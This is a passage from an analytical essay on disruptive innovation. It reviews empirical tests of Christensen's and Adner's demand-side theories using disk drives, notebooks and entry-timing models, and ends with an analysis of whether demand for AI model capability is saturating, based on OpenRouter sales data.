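The higher price per megabyte of 3.5-inch drives is not good evidence for Christensen either. Every drive had a minimum cost, so low-capacity drives were expensive per megabyte in any format. If a drive of either format cost $120 plus $3 per megabyte, a 40-megabyte drive would cost $240, or $6 per megabyte, and a 100-megabyte drive would cost $420, or $4.20 per megabyte. If the 3.5-inch drives held 40 megabytes and the 5.25-inch drives held 100, the smaller format would be cheaper per unit but more expensive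 per megabyte, as in Adner's series, even though physical size had no effect on price.

Separating the two explanations requires comparing drives of different sizes but the same capacity. Christensen attempted this by estimating the price of a cubic inch, at $4.72 in 1986 and six cents in 1989. A 5.25-inch drive of the usual half height took up about 75 cubic inches, and a 3.5-inch drive of the same height took up about 37. The space saved by the smaller drive was therefore worth nearly $180 in 1986 and about $2 in 1989.

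The first figure supports Christensen. The second is harder to interpret, because the smaller format won most of the desktop market while the premium for small size was disappearing. The later buyers may have been saving money, as Adner thought. Or they may have already redesigned their computers, and so needed a 3.5-inch drive but had no use for an even smaller one.

Some desktop makers wanted small drives early on. *DTACK REVISITED*, which summarises a 1995 article by Bower and Christensen, reports that Conner and Quantum created a market for 3.5-inch drives that could fit small desktop cases as well as Compaq's portables. Adner's description of a desktop maker with no interest in size probably fits most of the market better than it fits these first customers.

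### What the smaller format was worth

Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, estimated demand for the two formats from worldwide sales between 1981 and 1998. His main subject is why established firms adopt new technology late, but to study it he first had to work out how buyers trade off price, capacity and format. In his model, the average utility of a drive is

*u* = *a* + *b*₁ × price + *b*₂ × (1 if the drive is 3.5-inch, otherwise 0) + *b*₃ × ln(capacity) + popularity.

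Popularity stands for everything else that makes a drive attractive, such as reliability. Individual buyers' tastes vary randomly around the average, so if one drive has a utility of *u*₁ and another has *u*₂, the ratio of the first drive's sales to the second's is *e*^(*u*₁ − *u*₂).

An unusually attractive drive is likely to be expensive and still sell well, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Igami corrected for this mainly by using the prices of the same kind of drive in another region or for another type of buyer. Those prices move with production costs but should not depend on local tastes. The correction more than tripled the estimated effect of price.

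His preferred estimates are −3.28 for each $1,000 of price, 0.91 for the 3.5-inch format and 1.20 for the logarithm of capacity. Dividing the format and capacity estimates by the price effect converts them into dollars. He also estimated two other versions of the model. One treats the world as a single market. In the other, a "nested" version, buyers may switch more readily between drives of the same format than between formats.

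| Version of the model | Value of the 3.5-inch format | Value of doubling capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | $277 | $254 |
| Single world market | $251 | $202 |
| Nested | $1,043 | $276 |

All three versions suggest that buyers would pay extra for the smaller format at equal capacity, though the amount is very uncertain and, in the single-market version, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Igami prefers the first version because it uses more detailed data and the rest of his model cannot accommodate the nests.

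Igami's preferred estimates can be applied to a hypothetical choice between a 100-megabyte drive at $500 and a 60-megabyte drive in a smaller format at $360. Assuming equal popularity, the smaller drive would win 68 percent of the sales that go to these two drives. If buyers placed no value on the format itself, it would win 46 percent. The lower price almost makes up for the lower capacity, which supports Adner, but the cheaper drive wins a majority only because buyers also like the format.

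This evidence is better than average prices, but it is inconclusive. The $277 covers everything that distinguished 3.5-inch drives from larger ones throughout the period, and size may be only part of it. Igami treats both formats as serving desktop computers, whereas Christensen found that the first 3.5-inch drives went mostly into portables, so the estimate may include laptop makers' preferences. It is also an average over 18 years, while Christensen's figures suggest that the premium for size almost disappeared within three years.

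Changes in a product's popularity are also hard to interpret. Igami found that the 3.5-inch format overtook the 5.25-inch format in popularity in 1992, after allowing for price and capacity. Something he did not measure had changed, which could have been the drives or, as Tripsas would suggest, what buyers wanted.

This model uses the logarithm of capacity, so diminishing marginal utility is an assumption. Every doubling of capacity is worth $254, so an extra megabyte is worth about $18 to a buyer with 20 megabytes and under $4 to a buyer with 100. Igami's figures show that buyers valued capacity, but he did not test whether another curve would have fit better.

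### Mount's model of four computer markets

Mount built a larger model and simulated it with data on worldwide shipments of disk drives to the mainframe, minicomputer, desktop and portable markets. The model combines a model of how customers choose with a model of how innovations spread. A drive's utility to a market segment depends on how customers in that segment weigh the drive's attributes and on their "optimal demand", the level of performance they want. Mount used these utilities to calculate the probability that each segment would adopt each format.

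In this model, drive technology improves at one rate, while a segment's "absorptive capacity", its ability to use more performance, grows at another. Adner held buyers' needs fixed. Letting them grow brings the model closer to the real computer market, where new software kept raising them.

The rate at which buyers' needs grow can matter a great deal. A drive that has half the required capacity and improves by 50 percent a year would catch up in under four years if needs grew by 25 percent a year, but would take ten years if they grew by 40 percent. Buyers who quickly find uses for extra performance could thus protect an established technology for a long time.

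Mount reports that the model could estimate the successive waves of disruption in the industry. He then ran simulations in which he moved the segments' preferences for capacity closer together, isolated the segments' preferences from one another, raised or lowered optimal demand, or changed the growth rates. He found that the distance between preferences, the level of optimal demand, and both growth rates directly influenced how fast disruption happened and how likely it was.

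These results agree with Adner's main claim that the relation between segments' preferences affects the outcome. But they come from the industry that inspired the theory, and a model with this many adjustable parts should be able to reproduce a history its author already knows. Mount lists further validation as future work. His experiments also show how the simulated buyers respond to a change in preferences, which helps in understanding the model but is less informative about the computer makers of the 1980s.

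The thesis includes a ranking of drive attributes and a focus-group survey. By 2012, however, everyone in the industry knew which formats had won. People who rank attributes after the event may give the winner's advantages more weight than buyers gave them at the time.

Mount also found that disruption is "not always absolute", because the old and new products can coexist under certain conditions. This is plausible, and pagers in hospitals are a real example. In a simulation, though, some coexistence may result from the rule that divides sales between products. Under the rule Igami used, a drive whose utility is 2 lower than its rival's still gets 12 percent of their combined sales, and no drive's share falls to zero. In Adner's model, by contrast, buyers never buy a product that offers less performance than they need.

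### Graphics cards

Adner and Levinthal's 2001 model predicts instead that firms will keep improving a product at a stable price even after it meets buyers' needs. In *Technology cycles in the computer peripherals sector*, Olbina (2021) set out to test this prediction on graphics cards for personal computers. He writes that the theory came from mathematical modelling and that nobody in the management literature had tested it empirically.

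Graphics cards are a sensible test case because their performance is easy to measure and improves quickly. But new games keep requiring faster cards, much as new software required faster computers, so a stable price for ever faster cards would not prove that buyers had enough performance.

A stronger test would compare people who play new games with people who play old ones. If the theory is right, players of old games should pay very little extra for a faster card but still choose it when prices are equal.

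*The Technological Conundrum* provides some related evidence from whole computers. It estimates how buyers' brand preferences changed over time and concludes that technological advance can often lead to commoditisation, in which customers come to see rival products as interchangeable. Adner and Levinthal's satisfied buyers would behave in roughly this way. But a brand can also lose its premium because competitors have caught up, even if buyers still want every improvement.

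### Price and changes in market share

The tests described so far concern computers and their parts, but Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, collected data on 36 technologies in seven markets, including lighting, printers, music recording and painkillers. They included every technology that firms had sold in each market, so the sample contains failures as well as successes.

Under one definition, demand disruption occurs when products based on a new technology outsell those based on the dominant one. The new technology may be better or worse on the main attribute, so the term covers more cases than Christensen had in mind. Better performance doesn't guarantee disruption. Incandescent lamps kept the largest share of the lighting market for decades after other lamps began to outperform them.

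Sood and Tellis modelled firm disruption, in which a firm using the new technology overtakes the largest firm using the most popular technology. They estimated the chance that this would occur in any given year if it had not yet occurred. They did not separately estimate what predicts demand disruption, because in their data it generally happened at the same time as firm disruption or soon after.

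That chance was higher if the new technology was cheaper than the dominant one when it entered the market, and if its performance had recently improved faster. It was lower if the technology was worse on the main attribute at entry. This fits the demand-side models reasonably well. A worse product usually fails to take over, but a low price and rapid improvement help it.

The evidence for the effect of price is weaker than it appears from the statistics. Only about eight of the 36 technologies led to firm disruption. Of the 17 that entered with worse performance, only about two were cheaper than the dominant technology at entry. When Sood and Tellis tried to test whether some factors mattered more in combination, the estimation failed, probably because there were too few events.

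They also measured price at the wrong time to test Adner's model. In that model, the invader starts in a niche, where it may charge a high price, and cuts its price before its first mainstream sale. The test needs the price at the time mainstream buyers begin to find the product acceptable, which can be many years after entry.

### Notebooks and desktops

Adner remarked in 2002 that notebook computers were already good enough for many desktop users but were too expensive to displace desktops. If he was right, notebooks should have displaced more desktops as they became cheaper.

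The research firm Current Analysis found that notebooks first outsold desktops in a sample of American shops in May 2005, when they made up 53 percent of computer sales. Notebook prices had fallen by 17 percent in a year and desktop prices by 4 percent. Worldwide, notebook shipments first exceeded desktop shipments in the third quarter of 2008, when the research firm iSuppli counted 38.6 million notebooks and 38.5 million desktops.

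Adner was right that price was holding notebooks back. But notebooks still cost more than desktops on average when they overtook them, so a lower unit price can't be the whole explanation. If a notebook costs $600 more than a similar desktop, only people who value portability at more than $600 will buy it. If the gap shrinks to $200, people who value portability at between $200 and $600 will switch too. These buyers are paying for a new attribute, as in Christensen's account, and the falling price determines how many people buy.

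Notebooks were also getting better. Windrum, Frenken and Green describe the main design problem in portable computers as a conflict between screen size and weight, since a larger screen needs a larger, heavier battery. Designers therefore looked for more efficient batteries and new types of screen. A desktop user who wanted a large screen would have benefited from that work even if they didn't care about weight. Wireless networks spread in the same years and made it more useful to carry a computer around, so the value of portability probably rose too.

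The shipment figures don't show how many people replaced a desktop with a notebook. In the quarter when notebooks took the lead, their shipments were almost 40 percent higher than a year earlier, while desktop shipments were only 1.3 percent lower. Much of the growth must have come from people who would not otherwise have bought a desktop that quarter, such as students buying a first computer or families buying a second.

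### Measuring preferences in advance

In all these cases, researchers looked for an explanation after they knew the outcome. To predict disruption with Adner's model, a firm would have to estimate overlap, asymmetry and thresholds while the new technology was still in its niche. Sales records help little at that stage. In 1985, for example, desktop makers had bought too few 3.5-inch drives to show what they thought of them.

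A conjoint survey doesn't need past sales. A researcher could ask desktop and laptop makers to choose among hypothetical drives that differ in capacity, compactness and price, and estimate from their answers how strongly each segment responds to a given percentage increase in each attribute. If the responses to capacity and compactness are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the segment's weight on capacity in Adner's formula is

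*γ* = *k*₁/(*k*₁ + *k*₂).

For example, responses of 1.8 and 0.2 from desktop makers would give a weight of 0.9, and responses of 1 and 1 from laptop makers would give 0.5. These are the weights in Adner's disruption case.

The answer depends on how the researcher measures compactness. Suppose the survey measured it by volume, and drives keep their proportions as they shrink. A drive that is 1 percent shorter then has about 3 percent less volume. If the researcher measures compactness by length instead, buyers' response to a 1 percent change becomes three times as large, although their preferences are the same.

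| | Compactness by volume | Compactness by length |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop makers' weight on capacity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Laptop makers' weight on capacity | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Overlap | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Symmetry measure | 0.4 | 0 |

The preferences are as lopsided as in Adner's disruption case if size is measured by volume, but perfectly symmetrical if it is measured by length. One solution is to multiply each response by the typical yearly progress in that attribute. Length shrinks about a third as fast as volume, so both then give the same result. But the measure then depends on how fast engineers make progress as well as on what buyers want, and a forecaster has to predict both.

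A survey would also have to be very precise, because the size of the asymmetry can depend on whether the mainstream weight is 0.9 or 0.99. Desktop makers with a weight of 0.9 care 9 times as much about capacity as about compactness, while those with a weight of 0.99 care 99 times as much. In a survey, both groups would appear to hardly care about compactness.

Thresholds are easier to find if the survey includes poor products at very low prices. A computer maker who rejects a 20-megabyte drive at $300 but accepts it at $150 has a low willingness to pay. One who rejects it at any price has a threshold above 20 megabytes. If the drive sells for $300, ordinary sales data can't distinguish the two, because neither maker buys it.

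A survey can also measure in advance how quickly extra performance loses its value, if it includes options that perform better than anything people can yet buy. The broadband surveys by Prince and by Waldman and their colleagues come close to this, but the researchers don't use the results to predict when one technology will displace another.

A survey's accuracy depends on how well respondents can picture using the product. In 1985, Seagate's customers were judging a small drive for computers they had already designed. A better survey might have asked office workers whether they would pay more for a desktop computer that took up less desk space, since a computer maker's interest in small drives depends on what its own customers want.

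Once a new technology has some sales, a researcher can add data on actual purchases. Igami's method would work for this if the researcher used only the figures available up to a given year. The tools existed early enough to do this for disk drives. Shape of Code's *how has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) identifies a 1988 master's thesis by Cohen as the first study to estimate how microcomputers' features affected their prices, using data on computers sold between 1976 and 1987. But a forecaster in 1988 could not have known that the unexplained popularity of the 3.5-inch format would overtake that of the larger format four years later.

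Sood and Tellis came closest to real prediction. They left out one technology at a time, estimated their model on the other 35 and used it to predict whether and when the missing one would cause disruption. They report that the predictions were mostly good. However, their method predicts disruption only when the risk passes a cutoff, and they chose a cutoff that balanced false alarms against missed cases, which a forecaster could not do without knowing the outcomes. Their predictions used prices, performance and the type of firm, but no measure of what buyers wanted.

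None of these studies estimated overlap, asymmetry and thresholds before a technology reached the mainstream and then checked the forecast against what happened. A fair test would have to include technologies that later failed, such as the Kittyhawk. A method that always predicted disruption would look accurate if it were tested only on successes such as the 3.5-inch drive.

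## Choosing when to enter and when to respond

In *Disruptive Timing* (*Management Science*, 2025), Leon Yang Chu, Guang Li, Andy Wu and Brian Wu treat the date of disruption as the result of two decisions. An entrant with a new technology decides whether and when to enter the market, and the incumbent then decides whether and when to switch to that technology. Each firm pays a fixed cost to enter or switch. Unlike the firms in Adner's simulation, both look ahead, and the entrant picks its date knowing how the incumbent will respond.

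An entrant in this model may gain by waiting when the new technology improves slowly and by entering sooner when it improves fast. This is the opposite of what one might expect, and it depends on where the improvement comes from.

### General progress and a firm's own learning

General progress, such as better components or scientific advances, helps every firm that uses a technology. A firm's own learning helps only that firm, and it begins when the firm puts the technology on the market. An incumbent that switches gives up what it learned about the old technology and starts learning about the new one from scratch.

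Both kinds of improvement raise a product's "technological strength" at a steady rate. The strength of an incumbent that keeps the old technology is, at time *t*,

*I*old + *μ*old × *t* + *ℓ*old × *t*,

where *I* is the technology's initial strength, *μ* its rate of general progress and *ℓ* the firm's rate of learning. An entrant that arrives at time *T* has a strength of

*I*new + *μ*new × *t* + *ℓ*new × (*t* − *T*).

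Until the entrant arrives, nobody is learning about the new technology, so it gains on the incumbent's product only if *μ*new − *μ*old > *ℓ*old, meaning that its general progress outpaces the old technology's by more than the incumbent's rate of learning. Chu and colleagues call this the fast case and the opposite the slow case. After entry, the entrant learns too, and it gains on an incumbent that never switches if *μ*new + *ℓ*new > *μ*old + *ℓ*old. A new technology can therefore fall further behind before entry and start catching up afterward.

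### How the market divides

A customer's willingness to pay for a product is its strength plus a random amount that stands for personal taste. The parameter *β* measures how much customers differ in taste. If the incumbent's product leads by *L*, the entrant's share of the market is

1/(1 + *e*^(*L*/*β*)).

This is the logit rule, which Igami also used for disk drives. If the incumbent leads by 1 and *β* is 1, the entrant gets 27 percent of customers. Raising *β* to 4 increases the entrant's share to 44 percent, because more people have a personal reason to prefer the weaker product.

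Chu and colleagues illustrate the model with several sets of numbers. In one, *β* is 1, the incumbent leads by 0.2 when the entrant arrives, and the entrant then gains 1.4 per unit of time. In another, the incumbent leads by 1.2 and its lead grows by 0.1 per unit of time. The incumbent never switches in either example. The formula gives these shares for the entrant:

| Time since entry | Entrant gains on the incumbent | Entrant falls further behind |
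|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 23% |
| 1 | 77% | 21% |
| 2 | 93% | 20% |
| 3 | 98% | 18% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 4% |

In both examples, general progress is slower in the new technology than in the old one. The entrant wins in the first example because it learns quickly, at a rate of 1.7, while the incumbent has nothing more to learn about the old technology.

The incumbent in the first example could have kept half the market by switching as soon as the entrant arrived, but it makes more profit by keeping the old technology and losing the whole market. Each firm earns a fraction of the value it adds to the market. That value is *β* × ln(1 + *e*^(lead/*β*)), where the firm's lead is negative if it is behind. In these examples the fraction is 1, and the firms discount future profit at a rate of 0.4. Half the market for ever is then worth 1.73, or 0.23 after subtracting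 the switching cost of 1.50. Keeping the old technology until the customers have gone is worth 0.52.

In the second example the entrant eventually loses the market, an outcome that Chu and colleagues call pretend disruption. Entering is still worthwhile, since the entrant's profits are worth about 0.54 and entry costs 0.20. The entrant takes 23 percent of the market immediately, which an observer could easily mistake for the beginning of a takeover.

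Neither calculation includes prices, although a low unit price decided the outcome in Adner's simulation. Chu and colleagues also solved a version in which the firms compete on price, and report the same types of disruption.

### Waiting until the incumbent won't respond

In the slow case, the longer the entrant waits, the larger the incumbent's lead at the moment of entry. If the entrant arrives before a threshold date, the incumbent's best response is to switch immediately, and the two share the market. If the entrant arrives on that date or later, the incumbent's best response is never to switch, because it is doing too well with the old technology. The entrant can then take the whole market if it learns fast enough.

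The threshold date comes later when customers differ more. Suppose only *β* changes in the first example, from 1 to 2. Sharing the market is now more profitable, because fewer customers change supplier over a small difference in quality. If the entrant arrives at time 0, switching is worth 1.97 to the incumbent and staying is worth 1.55, so the incumbent switches. The entrant earns 2.97 after paying 0.50 to enter.

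If the entrant waits until about time 2, the incumbent's lead at entry grows from 0.2 to 0.8, and staying becomes as good as switching. The entrant then meets no response. Its profit, discounted for the delay, is about 3.66, so it does better by waiting, even though it loses two units of time in the market. Doubling *β* moves the threshold date from 0 to about 2. Chu and colleagues prove that a threshold date above zero always moves later as *β* rises.

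Chu and colleagues' real example is content delivery networks, which store copies of websites around the world so that pages load quickly. Akamai, founded in 1998, built its network from specialised hardware. Cloudflare entered with software running on ordinary hardware, more than ten years after that approach became well known. By then Akamai had too much invested in its own system to change easily. Chu and colleagues admit they cannot tell whether Cloudflare delayed for this reason.

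Waiting also seems riskier in practice than in the model, which has only one potential entrant. If two firms could enter with the same technology, one could enter and start learning while the other waited. Waiting is probably safe only for an entrant with a patent or some other protection from imitators.

### Hurrying so that the incumbent falls behind

In the fast case, the new technology gains on the old one even before anyone sells it. An incumbent may now wait after the entrant arrives and then switch. It then learns at the same rate as the entrant but never makes up for its late start. The table shows what the incumbent loses by delaying, using illustrative values of 1 for *β*, 1.2 for the learning rate and again 0.4 for the discount rate.

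| Incumbent's delay after entry | Its share after switching | Value of its profits from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.07 |

An incumbent that has to pay 0.50 to switch might do so after one unit of time, but not after two. An entrant can take advantage of this by arriving early, while the old technology is still much better and the incumbent earns more by keeping it. By the time the new technology has caught up, the incumbent is so far behind in learning that switching is no longer profitable. If the entrant had waited until the old technology had lost most of its lead, the incumbent could have followed almost immediately.

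The argument for hurrying depends heavily on the assumption that the disadvantage of a late start is permanent. If learning slowed as firms gained experience, or if the incumbent could hire the entrant's engineers, the two firms' shares would drift back towards half each. Chu and colleagues list changes in the speed of learning and learning between firms as subjects for later work.

Chu and colleagues suggest that Samsung hurried in this way with its folding phone. It released the Galaxy Fold in 2019 at $1,980, with a hinge that let in dust and a plastic screen that fingernails could scratch. Samsung had promised a million units and sold fewer than half of them. But it was on its seventh version by 2025, and they think its head start may have discouraged Apple from following sooner. They acknowledge that this is a guess about what Apple would otherwise have done.

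### The types of disruption

Combining the two firms' choices gives five types of disruption, plus the pretend kind:

| Type | Entrant | Incumbent | Entrant's share | Case | Suggested example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Enters at once | Never switches | Rises to 100% | Slow or fast | Small disk drives |
| Postponed | Waits | Never switches | Rises to 100% | Slow or fast | Cloudflare and Akamai |
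| Passing | Enters at once | Switches later | Rises, then settles | Fast | OpenAI and Google |
| Phased | Waits | Switches later | Rises, then settles | Fast | Samsung and Apple |
| Partial | Enters at once | Switches at once | Constant | Slow or fast | Robinhood and Charles Schwab |
| Pretend | Enters at once | Never switches | Falls to 0% | Slow | None |

The incumbent survives in the passing, phased and partial types, and only its old technology disappears. Charles Schwab, for instance, used to charge a commission on each share trade. It dropped its commissions after Robinhood offered trades without one, and both firms are still in business.

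A very fast technology is often less dangerous to an incumbent than a moderately slow one, because it gives the incumbent a good reason to switch. With a slower technology, the incumbent can spend years improving its old product, which is still better, while the entrant gets all the experience with the new technology. *Strategic Experimentation and Disruptive Technological Change* (Schivardi and Schneider) also links slow diffusion to a change of market leader, using a model in which firms are unsure how good the new technology will become.

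The types of disruption are hard to tell apart while they are happening. Perfect and passing disruption look identical until the incumbent switches to the new technology. Chu and colleagues argue that Google could rationally leave part of the search market to ChatGPT for a time, since switching its search engine to generative AI at once would have cost it tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in profit. The same delay would be consistent with a firm being driven out of the market. To predict which outcome will follow, a forecaster would need to separate general progress from each firm's learning, and an entrant's rate of learning is unknown before it enters.

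### If extra strength lost its value

In this model, willingness to pay rises one for one with technological strength, however strong the product already is, whereas the 2001 and 2002 models relied on diminishing utility. Strength could be taken to measure value to customers already, since general progress in this model includes changes in what they want. On that reading, though, an established product would have to keep gaining value at the same rate even after most buyers had enough performance.

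Restoring diminishing utility could remove the reason to wait. Suppose that *β* is 1 and that willingness to pay is 4 times the fourth root of strength, which is the formula for the buyer in the 2001 model with strength in place of benefit. The old product has a strength of 16 and gains 3 a year. The new one has a strength of 1 and gains 2 a year while its owner stays out of the market, so this is the slow case.

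| | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's lead in strength | 15 | 25 |
| Incumbent's lead in willingness to pay | 4.00 | 1.85 |
| Entrant's share if it arrives then | 2% | 14% |

The incumbent's technical lead grows, but customers care less about it each year. An entrant that waited for the incumbent to become entrenched would find it becoming less so. On this curve, the incumbent's lead in willingness to pay begins to grow again after about 33 years, but so slowly that the entrant could still start with 14 percent after a century. A comparison of slow and fast progress would therefore have to consider what progress is worth to customers, which changes as products improve, and not just the rate of progress.

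Hurrying to switch would also work less well. If the incumbent switches late and has a strength of 1 when the entrant has 16, customers will pay 4 for the incumbent's product and 8 for the entrant's, and the incumbent gets 2 percent of the market. Once both strengths have risen by 240, customers will pay 15.76 and 16, and the incumbent's share is 44 percent. With linear willingness to pay, a fixed gap in strength would have kept its share constant. Switching late is more attractive if the lost customers eventually return, although a firm that discounts the future heavily may not wait for them.

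Functional thresholds would matter too, because an entrant that hurried might sell nothing for years and would probably learn little from a product nobody used. These examples take the firms' dates as given, but the firms might choose different dates if customers valued strength in this way.

### A leader that adopts late

Sun and Lin also study the timing of adoption, but in their model two established firms can both license the new technology. The firms base their decisions on current profit and do not learn from experience, so neither can use its timing to discourage the other. The new technology is worse on the familiar attribute, but steadily becomes less so. If the licence fee is low and the firms are fairly evenly matched, the weaker firm adopts first. If the fee is high and the gap between the firms is large, only the leader ever adopts.

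Take the earlier example, in which each unit of distance costs a buyer 4 with the old technology and 2 with the new one, and the leader has a cost advantage of 3 in the old one. Suppose also that there is no licence fee, that the new product costs both firms 1 less than the leader's old one, and that its weakness costs each customer 0.50 less every year. Sun and Lin's formulas then give the following course of events:

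| Years after the rival adopts | What happens | Leader's profit per buyer | Rival's profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | Both use the old technology | 3.13 | 1.13 |
| 0 | The rival adopts | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| 2.4 | The rival catches up | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5.7 | The leader is about to adopt | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| After that | Both use the new technology | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the rival adopts the new technology, the leader still has 57 percent of the market and earns more than the rival. Sun and Lin consider this the most dangerous situation for a leader, because it sees no sign of a threat when it compares itself with its rival. If the rival had kept the old technology, the leader would have adopted the new one after about 4.4 years. The rival's adoption makes the leader wait longer, since there is less to gain from a technology that a competitor already uses.

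The leader could adopt early to protect its position, at the expense of current profit. But a firm from outside the industry has no old business to lose, so it would enter earlier still. Sun and Lin find that a leader that moved early enough to keep such a firm out would earn less than its existing rival. They illustrate the problem with Kodak, which at one point lost $60 on every digital camera it sold while Fuji was competing for its film customers. Digital cameras overtook film cameras in sales value in 2000, and Sun and Lin conclude that Kodak should have moved before then. They chose the example with hindsight, so it doesn't show that Kodak could have used the model to find the right date.

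The two models predict different consequences for a firm that adopts late. In Sun and Lin's model, the leader loses its advantage but earns as much as its rival once both have adopted. In *Disruptive Timing*, a firm that switches late stays behind permanently because its competitor has more experience. How long an incumbent can safely wait therefore depends on whether experience with the new technology stays inside the firm that gained it.

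## Is demand for AI capability saturating?

In Adner's model, a less capable product wins the mainstream when buyers already get enough performance and would rather save money. Whether something similar could happen with AI depends on how much buyers would still gain from more capable systems. Demand is saturated when better performance no longer changes what buyers choose or how much they pay.

Demand for AI capability can saturate within a single use. A tourist who wants to read a menu may get a good enough translation from last year's AI model and have no reason to want this year's. Saturation across all uses is much harder to reach, because a better model may make new uses possible. The same tourist might let a better model negotiate a lease in a foreign language. Demand for capability would then keep growing even if nobody needed better menu translations.

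### Users with different thresholds

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) shows how total demand for large language models (LLMs) can grow while individual uses saturate. In its model, each user has a quality threshold, much like the functional threshold of 2001, and buys only if the LLM's quality reaches it. Further quality makes no difference to that user, but total demand still rises because a better LLM also satisfies users with higher thresholds.

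Hao and Merrill assume that the number of users with a threshold near *q* is proportional to 1/*q*^(1 + *γ*), where *γ* describes how quickly demanding users become rare. Adding up the users with thresholds between 1 and *q* gives

demand = (1 − *q*^(−*γ*))/*γ*,

or ln(*q*) when *γ* is 0. They take the highest price a firm can charge for its output to be proportional to this number.

If *γ* is above 0, each doubling of quality adds fewer users than the one before, and demand never exceeds 1/*γ*. If *γ* is 0, each doubling adds the same number. If *γ* is negative, each doubling adds more than the last. The formula gives these values:

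| *γ* | Upper limit of demand | Demand at quality 10 | Demand at quality 100 | Gain from doubling quality from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 3% |
| 0 | none | 2.30 | 4.61 | 15% |
| −0.77 | none | 6.35 | 43.7 | 73% |
| −1 | none | 9.00 | 99.0 | 101% |

Saturation across all uses therefore requires *γ* above 0. Hao and Merrill treat 0 as a reasonable default, but find that a value of about −0.77 would make the industry's current spending profitable. At that value, once quality is high, doubling it multiplies demand by about 1.7.

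In the model, quality grows roughly with the 0.3 power of both the LLM's size and the amount of text used to train it. Doubling quality therefore takes about ten times as much of each, and about a hundred times as much computation, unless training methods improve. Even with a *γ* of −0.77, a hundredfold increase in computation would less than double demand.

### What spending on training can show

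Hao and Merrill didn't get the −0.77 from data on buyers. They worked out how fast a profit-maximising firm would increase its spending on training for each value of *γ*, and looked for the value that matched what AI companies were doing. Computation per dollar was growing by a factor of 1.37 a year and the efficiency of training methods by a factor of 3. With these figures, their formula for the yearly growth factor of spending is

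1.37^((1 − 0.3*γ*)/(1 + 0.3*γ*)) × 3^(−*γ*/(1 + 0.3*γ*)).

The formula equals about 8.6 when *γ* is −1, though Hao and Merrill give 7.59. Training computation was actually growing by a factor of 5 a year, which matches the formula when *γ* is about −0.77.

The argument assumes that companies are spending the right amount. If they are spending too much, demand could be growing far more slowly than a *γ* of −0.77 implies. The formula also gives an upper limit on profitable growth, so even if companies are spending the right amount, −0.77 is only the highest value *γ* could have.

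The comparison also mixes units, since the formula limits growth in dollars while the factor of 5 refers to computation. A dollar bought 1.37 times as much computation each year, so spending grew by a factor of about 3.65, which gives a *γ* of about −0.62. Hao and Merrill derive a separate limit of 4.11 for a *γ* of exactly 0, and 3.65 is below that too. With this correction, the comparison barely restricts *γ*.

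Another difficulty is that the firm in their model is a monopolist. Rivals may keep improving a product that a monopolist would leave alone, as in Adner and Levinthal's simulation. AI companies compete intensely, so they might spend heavily on better models even if total demand had nearly stopped responding to quality.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a stronger claim in a 2025 essay that Hao and Merrill quote. He wrote that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and that he saw no reason for investment to stop growing soon. Hao and Merrill note that he has an interest in saying so and that the claim isn't well defined. Data on what buyers choose are more informative.

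### How fast AI models lose their customers

Much of that data comes from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. They pay per token (a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes) and can switch models by changing one setting. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs weekly sales on the site from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of its pages. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 AI developers.

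A version of an AI model doesn't change after its release, so if it loses customers, something else must be the cause, usually a better alternative. Zhang and colleagues focus on frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability at release. The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the share it lost in its first year.

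Zhang and colleagues measured capability by combining many benchmark results into one scale, whose unit is one standard deviation of capability among the models on sale. They then used a logit model, like Igami's for disk drives, to estimate how a version's share depends on its capability, price, speed and other features. The coefficient on capability, *θ*, is the capability sensitivity of demand. A version that is one unit more capable than an otherwise identical one sells *e*^*θ* times as much. For the whole marketplace *θ* is 2.74, so the more capable version sells about 15 times as much.

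OpenRouter also sorts requests into twelve uses, and *θ* differs greatly among them. One unit of capability multiplies sales by about 21 in programming but by only 1.7 in trivia questions. If the models in a use improve by *g* units a year, a version with a share *s* should lose share at a yearly rate of

*θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*.

A fixed version should thus lose customers slowly if buyers care little about capability or if its rivals improve slowly. The table compares the predictions with what happened to frontier versions in seven of the uses:

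| Use | Capability sensitivity, *θ* | Yearly progress, *g* | Predicted weekly loss of share | Measured weekly loss | Weeks until share halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.03 | 1.04 | 5.7% | 7.8% | 9 |
| Technology | 2.06 | 1.08 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 14 |
| Legal | 1.51 | 0.95 | 2.7% | 3.1% | 22 |
| Role-play | 2.23 | 0.92 | 3.7% | 2.4% | 29 |
| Trivia | 0.54 | 1.08 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 37 |
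| Health | 1.59 | 1.07 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 38 |
| Translation | 1.83 | 0.94 | 3.1% | 0.0% | never |

The formula does well on average across the twelve uses, including for versions released after the period Zhang and colleagues used to estimate *θ*. Judging by which models buyers choose, programming is clearly far from saturated. Translation looks close to saturated, since a frontier version keeps its share of that use for a year even as better ones appear.

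### Why translation models keep their share

Translation buyers' *θ* is 1.83, but it should be near zero if they already had enough capability. This value is higher than in legal or health work and implies that a version should lose half its share in about 22 weeks. Slow progress isn't an obvious explanation either, because the models that translation buyers used improved almost as fast as those used in programming.

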